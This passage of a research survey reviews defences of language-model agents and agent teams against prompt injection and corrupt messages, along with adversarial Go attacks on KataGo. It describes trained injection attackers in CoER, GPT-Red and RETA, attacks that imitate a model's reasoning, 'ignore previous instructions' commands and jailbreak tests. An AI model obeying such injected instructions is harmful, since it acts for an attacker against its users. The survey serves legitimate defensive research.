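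*GRAD* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2026) monitors the sequence of steps in an agent's work, not messages in a team. For each new task, it adds a specialist with its own frozen copy of the network, instead of relying on a single moving reference. It later chooses the specialist whose training data most resemble the case being checked. Average accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.3 when one network was retrained on a mixture of old and new examples. GRAD assumes that the labelled data for each update are trustworthy, so it does not address poisoning.

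GRAD's results also show that a detector's lead on a fixed test can disappear on new cases. On one dataset, GRAD had an AUROC of 97.0%, compared with 91.7% for a simpler detector that read the steps in order. When Song and colleagues ran both on 47 newly generated cases, GRAD was 6 points behind, even though no attacker had adapted to it.

### The attacks behind the results

The table shows where the attacks came from in the experiments on agent teams. For G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, it covers the comparisons described above, not their original papers.

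| Detector | Source of the attacks | Attacker optimized against the detector |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Fixed sets, including attacks that imitate honest messages and attacks on a recommender | None in these comparisons |
| BlindGuard | The same fixed sets | None in these comparisons |
| XG-Guard | Fixed sets of altered instructions, tool misuse and false memories | None reported |
| AcMAS | Fixed sets, some imitating honest messages, with up to 40% of agents corrupted | None; left to future work |
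| SAIGuard | Fixed sets, plus altered messages between honest agents | None in the main experiments |
| AgentXposed | Four hidden and two open kinds of malicious agent, with instructions written in advance | None in the main experiments |
| OpenEvoShield | New variants on a schedule, then four unseen kinds | None; left to future work |

None of these experiments trained or designed an attacker to get past the finished detector. OpenEvoShield's test comes closest, because its attacks change during the run, but they change on a schedule and not in response to what the detector catches. Attacks that imitate honest messages are a harder test, but still a static one, because their designers chose the disguise without looking at the detector's scores.

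The low attack success rates were therefore measured against particular attacks, as was PIGuard's perfect score before its adaptive test. AcMAS might resist adaptive attacks better than a detector that reads text, because an attacker who can only feed text to an agent controls its activations only indirectly. Testing this would require giving an attacker AcMAS's scores and letting it search for inputs that still do harm.

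## Training attacker and defender in turns: Go programs and tool-using agents

When an adaptive test finds a working attack, the defender can retrain on it. The attacker can then train against the new defender, and the two can keep taking turns. Researchers have tried this on programs that play the board game Go and on language-model agents that use tools. Tool results are similar to teammates' messages because both are outside text that the agent needs for its work and that an attacker may have altered.

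### The ring attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search explores how the game might continue. KataGo plays better with more search steps per move, and with 64 steps it is already stronger than the best human players.

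The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues defeated were not very good at their games, so a more capable victim might have been harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games, even when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move.

The attacker lets KataGo build a chain of stones that closes into a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. People easily learn to avoid this trap, and even amateurs beat the attacker, which otherwise plays badly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this attack, called "cyclic" after the shape of the ring, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

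### Patching one attack at a time

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions typical of the attack to start a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker, but after Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against it, the attacker won 92% of games. This further training took 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, and the new attack differed only slightly from the old one.

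They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then has to capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the attacker's stones that had been effectively dead survives. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from a new ring attack to the practice games in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which beat the May 2024 version with a larger, longer ring.

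### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence trained the defender and the attacker in turns for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would not forget how to play ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues then froze the defender and trained the attacker against it.

Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it trained on. To test the last defender, the researchers trained a separate attacker that had never played the earlier defenders. They started from an early version of the original attacker, which could beat KataGo only when KataGo hardly searched at all. The new attacker again learned to exploit a ring, and it won 81% of games at 512 search steps after less than 5% as much training computation as the defender.

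The table shows how often attackers beat each version of the program.

| Defender | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
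| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| New architecture | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Most of the computation in alternating training goes into finding the next attack, and defending against a known attack takes little. The ninth-round attacker had still used only 26% as much computation as the defender in total, so most of the defender's total must have gone into learning Go before the rounds began.

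### What more search and a new architecture changed

The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. The original attacker had soon learned to win against both deep and shallow search. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps, even after training for the equivalent of 1,401 days on one graphics processor, and then stopped improving. The attacker from the ninth round did much better against deep search, but it had trained for longer and against every defender in the series.

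The defenders remained weak when they searched very little. Message filters may share this weakness, because they usually score a message in a single pass and have no search to correct a wrong initial score.

The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, an architecture that can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 search steps, the program played at about the level of top professionals. A retrained ring attack beat it in 78% of games, and the original attacker won 2.5% of games at 512 steps without retraining.

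This rules out the convolutional network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program practises against an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots. They also cite work from the same year in which a hybrid of the two architectures handled ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

### Going in circles and learning too narrowly

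Alternating training can go in circles when a defender that trains only on the newest attack loses its resistance to an older one. R-MACRL's mixtures of filters were meant to prevent this. Researchers can check for it by playing every saved attacker against every saved defender, because if training is going in circles, some old attackers will beat new defenders.

With at least 16 search steps, each new Go defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, because its training data still included games from every earlier round. It still lost to the next attacker because it could not apply what it had learned about one ring to a ring with a slightly different shape or different stones inside it.

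How much the defender learns from each round can therefore matter more than the number of rounds. Suppose each round blocks a share *g* of the attacks that still work. After *n* rounds, the share of the original attacks that still work is

$$(1-g)^n$$

Nine rounds leave 63% of attacks working if *g* is 5%, but only 4% if *g* is 30%. An attacker that keeps finding variations of one trick makes *g* small, because the defender then learns little from each round. Designers of alternating training therefore try to make their attackers more varied by keeping old opponents, using many different defenders or rewarding unfamiliar attacks.

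### CoER: an agent and its attacker trained together

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained a tool-using agent together with an attacker that plants instructions in its tool results. Both started from the language model Qwen3.5-9B. The agent does jobs such as shopping, banking or handling email, and the attacker can have several places to insert text in a single job. If the agent ignores an injection, the attacker sees what the agent did next and can write a different injection for a later tool result. The attacker cannot see the agent's private reasoning.

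Separate programs check whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished the user's task. The rewards depend on both answers:

| Outcome | Agent's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished, attack failed | 1 | 0.05 if every injection was in the right format, otherwise 0 |
| Task not finished, attack failed | −0.2 | The same |
| Attack succeeded, task finished or not | −1 | 1 |

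Let *S* be the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task safely and *A* the share in which the attack succeeds. The remaining runs, 1 − *S* − *A*, each earn −0.2, so the agent's average reward is

$$S-A-0.2\,(1-S-A)=1.2\,S-0.8\,A-0.2$$

An agent that refuses to do anything scores −0.2, which is worse than the untrained agent's score of about −0.06. The untrained agent finished 39.6% of tasks safely and fell for 41.3% of attacks. A low attack success rate alone can make a useless agent look secure. Lifelong Defender, a model trained in alternating rounds to refuse harmful requests in conversation, fell for only 2.4% of the same attacks but finished only 7.6% of tasks when nobody attacked it.

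Training has three stages:

1. The attacker learns from 3,995 successful attacks written by two stronger models. Otherwise it would rarely succeed at first and would have little to learn from.
2. The agent and attacker train together by reinforcement learning. The current versions face each other in 40% of the attacked runs. In another 25% the agent faces an old attacker, in 25% the attacker faces an old agent, and in the last 10% the agent faces a fixed attack.
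3. Saved attackers from the second stage attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers keep runs in which these "teachers" finished the task and resisted the attack, and fine-tune the agent to imitate them. There are 5,760 demonstrations, about 15% of which contain no attack.

### Most of the gain came from demonstrations

The main test has 1,187 cases and uses an attacker from the second stage. The attacker's weights are frozen, but it can still revise its injections during a task. The table gives averages over three evaluation runs.

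| Agent | Attack success | Tasks finished safely |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Trained with an attacker, no old opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Trained with an attacker and old opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Joint training accounts for about 38% of the reduction in attack success, and the demonstrations account for the other 62%. Training against old opponents made only a small difference. In a separate comparison, attack success was 28.5% with no old opponents, 28.0% when only the agent faced old attackers, 27.5% when only the attacker faced old agents, and 26.4% with both. Zhang and colleagues trained each version once, so chance could explain part of the two-point gap.

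The version in which only the agent faces old opponents follows the design of ARLAS, a 2025 method that trains a web-browsing agent and an attacker together. In ARLAS, the attacker always trains against the latest agent. CoER's comparison suggests that this pairing scheme protects the agent slightly less than giving both sides old opponents, though the comparison did not include ARLAS itself.

Zhang and colleagues also measured what joint training contributes to the third stage. They fine-tuned both the untrained model and the jointly trained one on demonstrations in which the teachers faced either fixed attacks or the jointly trained attackers. The table shows attack success after this fine-tuning.

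| Starting model | Teachers faced fixed attacks | Teachers faced jointly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Jointly trained | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Joint training helped by improving the starting model and by producing attackers that drew better demonstrations from the teachers. But imitation was also effective without joint training. An agent that learned only from teachers facing fixed attacks fell for 15.0% of attacks, compared with 25.8% for an agent trained jointly without demonstrations.

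The teachers already resisted this attacker well, with attacks succeeding in 0.4% of cases against GLM-5.2 and 5.1% against DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rate was also only 0.8% against GPT-5.4, which had no part in the training. These models may simply be more robust, but the attacker had trained only against versions of Qwen3.5-9B, and attacks often work poorly on models they were not developed against. By imitating other models, the final agent may have moved away from the behaviors this attacker had learned to exploit. A test with the same frozen attacker can't distinguish this shift from real robustness.

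### Stronger attacks on the finished agent

Besides the main test, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment in which four saved attackers each had two tries at every case. At least one of the eight tries succeeded in 5.0% of cases. The same attackers had helped to produce the demonstrations, so the agent had trained on attacks of this kind.

In another test, they froze the finished agent and kept training an attacker against it. Xue and colleagues ran the same test on their filter, except that the attacker here had already trained with the agent. The attacker's success rate started at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% with seven successful attacks, and then fell. No attacker was trained from scratch against the final agent.

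The result is encouraging, but the attacker may have got stuck, like the one-number sender that started with a shift of 10. At a success rate of 0.36%, it has only about one success to learn from in every 280 attempts. To address the same difficulty at the start of training, CoER gave the attacker successful examples to imitate. It could have done so again here, using attacks found by another method.

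Such attacks probably exist. On a different benchmark, AgentLAB, GPT-5.4 wrote the injections and could rewrite each one once after a failure. It succeeded in 14.1% of 949 cases against the finished agent, compared with 15.8% against the jointly trained agent before the demonstrations. The third stage had removed 99% of successful attacks in the main test, but only about a tenth here. AgentLAB also uses kinds of malicious goal that were absent from training, so the new attacker may not be the only reason for the difference. Either way, much of the protection was specific to the conditions the agent had trained under. The demonstrations still made the agent more useful under attack, raising the share of tasks finished safely from 70.4% to 77.1%.

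### GPT-Red and a population of defenders

OpenAI has done this kind of training on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models. The attacker can change one tool result or a few unimportant files. It can try drafts on the defender and see the responses before it submits an attack. An attack earns no reward if it breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real outsider could not reach.

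In early experiments with a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were also more likely to do this, and they did worse against other models. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, chosen partly because they resisted different kinds of attack. A trick that works on one defender then fails on another, so the attacker has to probe each model for its weaknesses. When the researchers replayed attacks found on one of nine defenders against the other eight, the attacks often failed, which indicates that the attacker had tailored them to specific defenders.

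The attacks became more elaborate during training. Early attacks were commands to ignore previous instructions. A later one imitated the model's private reasoning, so that the model treated the attacker's plan as a decision it had already made. In a direct-injection test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks of this kind, and GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded, even though it could test drafts on the model first. GPT-5.6 did worse in a second set of tests, resisting between just over half and 89% of attacks. The researchers had trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half, along with some kinds of task, for this second set. The resistance rates are low partly because the researchers picked the strongest attacks and because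 some test cases were ambiguous.

In all these tests, the defender trained last. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on its attacks. Results on earlier models suggest that another round of attacker training might find more working attacks. OpenAI had used less powerful versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2, and GPT-Red still found working attacks on all of them, though its success rate fell from each model to the next. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, and call robustness "far from solved".

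### Rewarding the attacker for new tricks

RETA, the defence presented in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, has only one round of training. An attacker trains against an undefended model, and the defender then trains on the successful attacks. The defender learns to check, before taking each action, whether it follows from the user's task.

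A pilot experiment showed why the attacks need variety. An attacker rewarded only for success concentrated on two templates. A defender trained on its attacks resisted those but became more vulnerable to one unfamiliar kind, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA's attacker therefore gets a bonus for new tricks, calculated as follows:

1. A language model writes a short description of the trick behind each injection, such as pretending that the user's task is finished or disguising the injected task as an item on a to-do list.
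2. An algorithm finds 32 basic tricks that, in combination, account for the descriptions collected so far.
3. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well those basic tricks explain a new injection. The bonus is 1 minus a quarter of the rating above 1, so a rating of 5 earns nothing and a rating of 2 earns 0.75.
4. Every 50 training steps, the algorithm adds successful tricks that it could not explain well and recalculates the 32 basic ones. The attacker then earns less for repeating them.

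To measure the effect, the researchers trained a new defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase and tested it on an attack it had not seen. Without the bonus, that attack's success rate rose from 20% to 25% over five phases; with the bonus, it fell from 50% to 20%. The trends favour the bonus, but the final rates differ by only 5 percentage points, and the run with the bonus started at a much higher rate.

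RETA was tested against newly trained attackers, unlike CoER and GPT-5.6. Three of the six adaptive attacks used against it trained an attack model for each combination of target model and defence, and the other three searched for injections directly. The average success rate across all six was 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. Each model had only 40 test cases, so 2.9% is seven successes in 240 attempts (six attacks on 40 test cases).

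However, the attackers were weak. The researchers chose the 40 cases because at least one simple fixed attack worked on the undefended model, so an attacker could have succeeded nearly every time by replaying the right one. Yet the six adaptive attacks succeeded on average only 32.1% of the time against undefended Qwen3-4B and 14.2% against undefended Llama. Even the genetic search, which was the most successful attack against RETA, reached only 57.5% on undefended Qwen3-4B. RETA was clearly better than the other defences under the same attacks, but a stronger attacker would probably succeed against it more often.

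In some of the successful attacks, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. This exposed a flaw in RETA, whose reward scores the reasoning and the final outcome separately and doesn't check that each action follows from the reasoning before it.

### A fresh attacker for every finished defence

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, used a more demanding test on a defence that involves no rounds at all. They give one copy of a model a clean request and another the same request with an injection added. Both inputs end in the same few tokens, about six, which mark the start of the model's reply. Training pushes the second copy's internal activations at those tokens towards the first copy's:

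$$\text{loss}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_{\ell,t}(\text{with injection})-h^{0}_{\ell,t}(\text{clean})\big\rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the activation vector at layer *ℓ* and shared token *t*, and 0 marks the original, frozen model. If the activations match, the model should begin its reply as if the injection were not there. An older method, output consistency training, instead teaches the model to produce the same reasoning and answer it gave to the clean request.

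For each finished defence, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write injections, with about 19,200 attempts. The injections had to make the target begin its answer with "Hacked!". The attackers succeeded 91% to 100% of the time against undefended models, so they were strong enough to make the test meaningful. The table gives attack success for both defences on the same benchmark. A fixed attack gets one try, while the trained attacker gets eight and needs only one success.

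| Model | Activations, fixed attacks | Activations, trained attacker | Outputs, fixed attacks | Outputs, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 63.0% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 59.3% | 2.5% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 49.5% | 17.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 37.0% | 27.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 96.3% | 3.1% | 98.1% |

The extra tries explain some, but not most, of the difference between fixed and trained attacks. On Qwen3-8B, at least one of eight tries by the trained attacker succeeds in 59.3% of cases, so a single try must succeed at least 10.6% of the time on average. That is about fifteen times the 0.7% for fixed attacks.

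Testing only with fixed attacks would also have led a defender to choose the wrong method for GPT-OSS-20B. Fixed attacks succeeded 27.6% of the time against the model trained on outputs and 39.3% against the one trained with the other method, but the trained attacker succeeded more often against the model trained on outputs. On Qwen3-8B, the success rates for the two methods differed by less than two percentage points with fixed attacks and by 35 with the trained attacker.

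The same defence did much better against jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues trained new attackers for that task too, and gave them up to 40 attempts at each harmful request. On Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning, none of the requests got through after activation training, compared with 100% and 97% without a defence. On Gemma-4-E4B, 33% got through after the same training. A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing, whereas an agent that encounters an injection still has to read the text around it and finish the user's task.

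## Voting over subsets of messages

Training on attacks protects an agent only as far as it can generalize from those attacks. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues describe the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), a defence that needs no attacks in training and does not try to identify which agent is lying. The receiving agent makes the same decision many times, each time from a different small subset of its messages, and then takes the majority or median result. AME is a certified defence, meaning that a proof bounds the effect of every attack within stated assumptions, the main one being that fewer than half of the messages are corrupt.

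### How the vote works

In a team of *N* agents, each agent receives *N* − 1 messages, and the attacker can replace up to *C* of them with anything. The agent trains with no attacker present, learning to act on only *k* randomly chosen messages at each step. Once trained, it applies the same policy to every subset of *k* messages. If it has a short list of actions, such as eight directions of movement, it takes the action with the most votes. If the action consists of continuous numbers, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of each number.

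A corrupt message can affect only the subsets that contain it. With nine agents, eight messages arrive. If two of them are corrupt, the number of clean subsets depends on *k*:

| Messages per subset | Subsets | Clean subsets | Clean majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | Yes |
| 3 | 56 | 20 | No |

The median is safe when more than half of the subsets are clean:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

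With pairs, the median lies halfway between the 14th and 15th of the 28 proposed values. Even if the values from all 13 contaminated pairs are enormous, the 15 lowest values are clean, so the median is too. With triples, the attacker may control 36 of the 56 values, which is enough to control the median. Single messages satisfy the condition whenever most senders are honest.

For a list of actions, the winner needs more votes than there are contaminated subsets:

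$$\text{winning votes}>\binom{N-1}{k}-\binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

In the example, that means at least 14 of the 28 votes. The agent can check this at every step without knowing who is lying, as long as it has an upper limit on the number of liars. If honest messages support different actions and no action gets 14 votes, the agent still acts, but without a guarantee.

### What the guarantee covers

When the agent chooses from a list of actions, the guarantee is that at least one clean pair would have chosen the winning action. An attacker can still change the outcome within this guarantee. Suppose 13 clean pairs favour braking and two favour accelerating. If the attacker can turn all 13 contaminated pairs towards accelerating, that action wins by 15 votes to 13, and the guarantee holds because two clean pairs also chose it. The attacker can then make the agent accelerate every time, when it would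 have done so only sometimes without an attack.

For continuous actions, each number in the chosen action lies between the lowest and highest values that clean subsets produce. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car's speed. If clean messages suggest driving at 40 or 50 miles per hour, 45 is probably safe too. But if half the clean subsets suggest steering left around an obstacle and half suggest steering right, a value in between steers the car into it.

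They also bound the total reward. For a list of actions, if the voting condition holds at every step, the reward under attack cannot fall below the lowest reward the agent could get from random clean subsets. For continuous actions, let *V̂* be the expected reward with random clean subsets. Under any attack within the assumptions,

$$\text{expected reward}\ \ge\ \hat V-\frac{\epsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

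Here *ε<sub>R</sub>* is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions within the clean range, and *ε<sub>P</sub>* measures how much the choice between them can change the probabilities of what happens next. The discount factor *γ* gives later rewards less weight, and *V*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible total reward. If *γ* is 0.99 and *ε<sub>P</sub>* is 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 99% of *V*<sub>max</sub>, even when *ε<sub>R</sub>* is zero. The bound is informative only when the clean subsets nearly agree or the choice between their actions hardly matters.

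### Tests against trained attackers

In the first test, FoodCollector, nine agents search for food of their own colour and tell one another when they see food of another agent's colour. In the second, ten distributors stock three products and share the demand they have observed. In the third, nine agents identify a handwritten digit, each from a small patch of the image. Sun and colleagues used pairs of messages in all three tests, which protects the median against two lying agents per team.

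The attackers were trained by reinforcement learning to minimize the reward of one chosen victim. Without a defence, the victim sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. With AME, the victim earned about the same reward in the first two tasks whether zero, one or two senders were corrupt.

With three corrupt senders, only 10 of the 28 pairs are clean, so the proof no longer applies. AME still did much better than the alternatives, probably in part because only three of the 18 contaminated pairs consist of two corrupt messages. The other 15 each contain an honest message, and the attacker has to push the policy towards the same harmful action despite that message. But without the proof, a better-trained attacker might succeed.

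The vote accounts for only part of the benefit. In one variant, the agent read a single random pair of messages at each step and did not vote. Its reward under attack was lower than with the full vote but still well above an undefended agent's. A random pair is clean 54% of the time, and an agent trained on pairs has presumably learned not to depend on any one sender.

Sun and colleagues also tried adversarial training. In FoodCollector they switched between training the victim and training the attacker every 200 epochs, for ten iterations. The resulting agent was no more robust than one with no defence. They suggest this was because the team was large, the agent could not know which channels the attacker would use, and the attacker could change messages too much for the agent to adapt.

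Adversarial training did help in tests by Yu and colleagues. Under strong attacks, agents trained this way finished tasks faster than undefended agents. However, the teams had only five agents, and none of the attackers learned over many episodes. The results are therefore compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, whose test is closer to what an adaptive attacker would do.

### Facts that only one agent knows

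AME relies on honest messages overlapping. Eight senders form 28 pairs of messages. If only one teammate has seen the food, its message is in 7 pairs, and the other 21 vote without it. If two teammates have seen it, 13 pairs contain at least one of their messages, the same number that two liars can contaminate. Counting votes therefore gives their report the same weight as a lie told by two agents. Most pairs include a fact only if at least three of the eight senders know it.

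This loss occurs even without attacks. Yu and colleagues ran AME in three tasks, including one where each agent is the only one that knows where its treasure is and needs the others to collect it. AME gave some protection against attacks but performed badly without them, which they attribute to agents missing information that only one sender has. The median that Mitchell and colleagues tried in the coverage task has the same drawback.

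The small team size also put AME at a disadvantage. With five agents, each receives four messages. If one is corrupt, exactly half of the six possible pairs are clean, so only subsets of one message satisfy the condition for the median. The attacks in this test also exceeded what the proof covers. At the highest setting, the attacker altered each message with a probability of 30%, so if it chose messages independently, at least two of the four were corrupt about 35% of the time.

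Larger teams can use larger subsets. With 30 agents and three liars, the median is protected for subsets of up to five messages. There are 118,755 subsets of five, so the agent would have to vote on a random sample of them, and the guarantee would then hold only with high probability.

Sun and colleagues suggest removing suspicious messages first. If a detector removes the message from one of the three liars, subsets of eight messages become safe. But if it removes an honest message instead, only 35% of those subsets are clean and the guarantee fails. Their proposed detector measures how far each message alone would move the agent's action from the median. It separated two attackers from six honest agents over twenty episodes, but those attackers had not trained to evade it. Using it to justify larger subsets would make AME's guarantee depend on a detector that attackers might learn to evade,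 which AME was designed to avoid.

Another certified method, CroMAC, from *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023), assumes no limit on the number of corrupted channels. Any such method has to limit something else, such as how far a message can change, because messages are useless if an attacker can replace every one of them entirely.

### Teams that share one model

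Language-model agents can vote too, but a majority is useful only if the voters don't all fail together, and they often do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

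A standard formula, which *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies to groups of related models, converts correlated votes into an effective number of independent ones. For *n* voters whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured these correlations on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 such answers are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so using different models helps, but 15 models are still worth only about 1.6 independent answers.

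*Hidden Clones* analyses a rule that gives each family of related models one vote, so the largest family does not dominate. This may not be enough, because *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that models of the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others.

AME's guarantee does not cover these honest mistakes, because it keeps the agent's action close to what clean messages suggest, even if those messages are wrong. AME also assumes that corrupting each sender takes separate effort, but an attacker may corrupt several agents with a single malicious text that they all read.

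Jain and colleagues measured replay rates of 67% against the same model and 12% against a different one. Suppose eight teammates all read the same injection, and each falls for it independently at these rates. The chance that fewer than half fall for it is about 8% if all eight run the model the attacker practised on, and 99% if they all run other models. Copies of one model probably respond more alike than this assumes, so they would tend to fall for an injection all together or not at all.

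Models with different names can still share weaknesses. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) count how many distinct attacks it takes to defeat a given share of a group of models. After they trained 20 varied classifiers of handwritten digits further on labels from a common teacher, far fewer attacks were enough to defeat 85% of the group, although attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before. Language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or a Claude model also shared more weaknesses than the models they were built from. A defender who tests each agent separately would not detect that the weaknesses are shared.

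*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends using different models and prompts wherever agents decide by consensus, and hiding the other agents' answers from each agent until it has given its own. Hiding answers stops one confident agent from swaying the rest before they vote, but it can't remove errors that the models learned in training.

A simple majority may also be the wrong rule when one kind of mistake does more harm than another. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 language models. In their model, shared errors keep the majority's error rate above a fixed level however many voters join. Setting the number of approvals required according to the harm from each kind of mistake lowered the expected loss by about 16% compared with majority voting.

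### Agreement when some agents lie

Computer scientists have studied voting with dishonest members since the early 1980s as the problem of Byzantine agreement. A Byzantine agent may do anything, including sending different messages to different receivers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the classical guarantees assume a fixed, known number of such agents, whereas a malicious text can spread from one language model to the next. AME has the same problem, since a limit of two dishonest agents no longer protects the vote once the text has compromised a third.

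Language-model agents also have trouble agreeing when all of them are honest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on one of their starting numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number, yet 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Mentioning that malicious agents might exist lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When malicious agents took part, they mostly prevented agreement and rarely caused a wrong one.

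The two models tested were small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. AME avoids the difficulty because the agents don't negotiate. Each receiver counts its own provisional decisions, which ordinary code can do. AME needs one run of the model for each subset, or 28 per decision in the nine-agent example. The agent's possible decisions also have to be comparable, since two written reports will hardly ever match word for word.

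Several designs weight votes instead of counting them equally. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) presents CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to confident agents. It measures confidence either by asking the agent or by reading its internal activations. When asked, a malicious agent can claim to be certain.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven agents: four strong models, two weaker ones and an attacker that always reported a confidence of 1.0. In the paper's own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each receiver scores the others' answers itself. It discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to a set number and only if they score below its own, and then revises its answer. The table shows the honest agents' accuracy before and after discussion when every agent received messages from every other.

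| Questions | Method | Strong agents | Weaker agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | CP-WBFT | 81% → 50% | 23% → 49% |
| Mathematics | SAC | 81% → 78% | 26% → 34% |
| Commonsense | CP-WBFT | 85% → 17% | 72% → 17% |
| Commonsense | SAC | 83% → 82% | 77% → 80% |

A single lying agent ruined the confidence-weighted vote, at least when agents reported their own confidence. SAC prevented the collapse, but the strong agents would have done slightly better on their own. On the 30 commonsense questions, average accuracy stayed the same in one network and fell in the other two, although Lee and colleagues write that SAC consistently improves performance.

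SAC's proof shows that every answer a receiver keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, but a persuasive wrong answer can also score that high. The attacker in these tests lied about its confidence, which SAC ignores. An adaptive attacker would instead write wrong answers that the receiver's model tends to accept. If the agents share a model, the attacker could practise on its own copy.

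### Checking messages against the receiver's own sensors

A receiver that can see part of the situation itself has evidence that no teammate controls. Self-driving vehicles that share what they see can use this evidence to choose which teammates to work with. *Among Us* (2023) presents ROBOSAC, in which a robot interprets the scene alone, then again with data from a random subset of teammates. If the two results conflict too much, the robot treats the subset as likely to contain an attacker and tries another subset.

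This approach also uses random subsets, but it does not require most of them to be clean. With two liars among eight teammates, a random pair is clean 15 times in 28, so the robot needs about two tries on average. With five liars, only 3 of the 28 pairs are clean and AME's guarantee no longer holds, but the robot would still find a clean pair after about nine tries on average. The approach assumes that the robot's own view is good enough to expose a lie, rather than that most teammates are honest.

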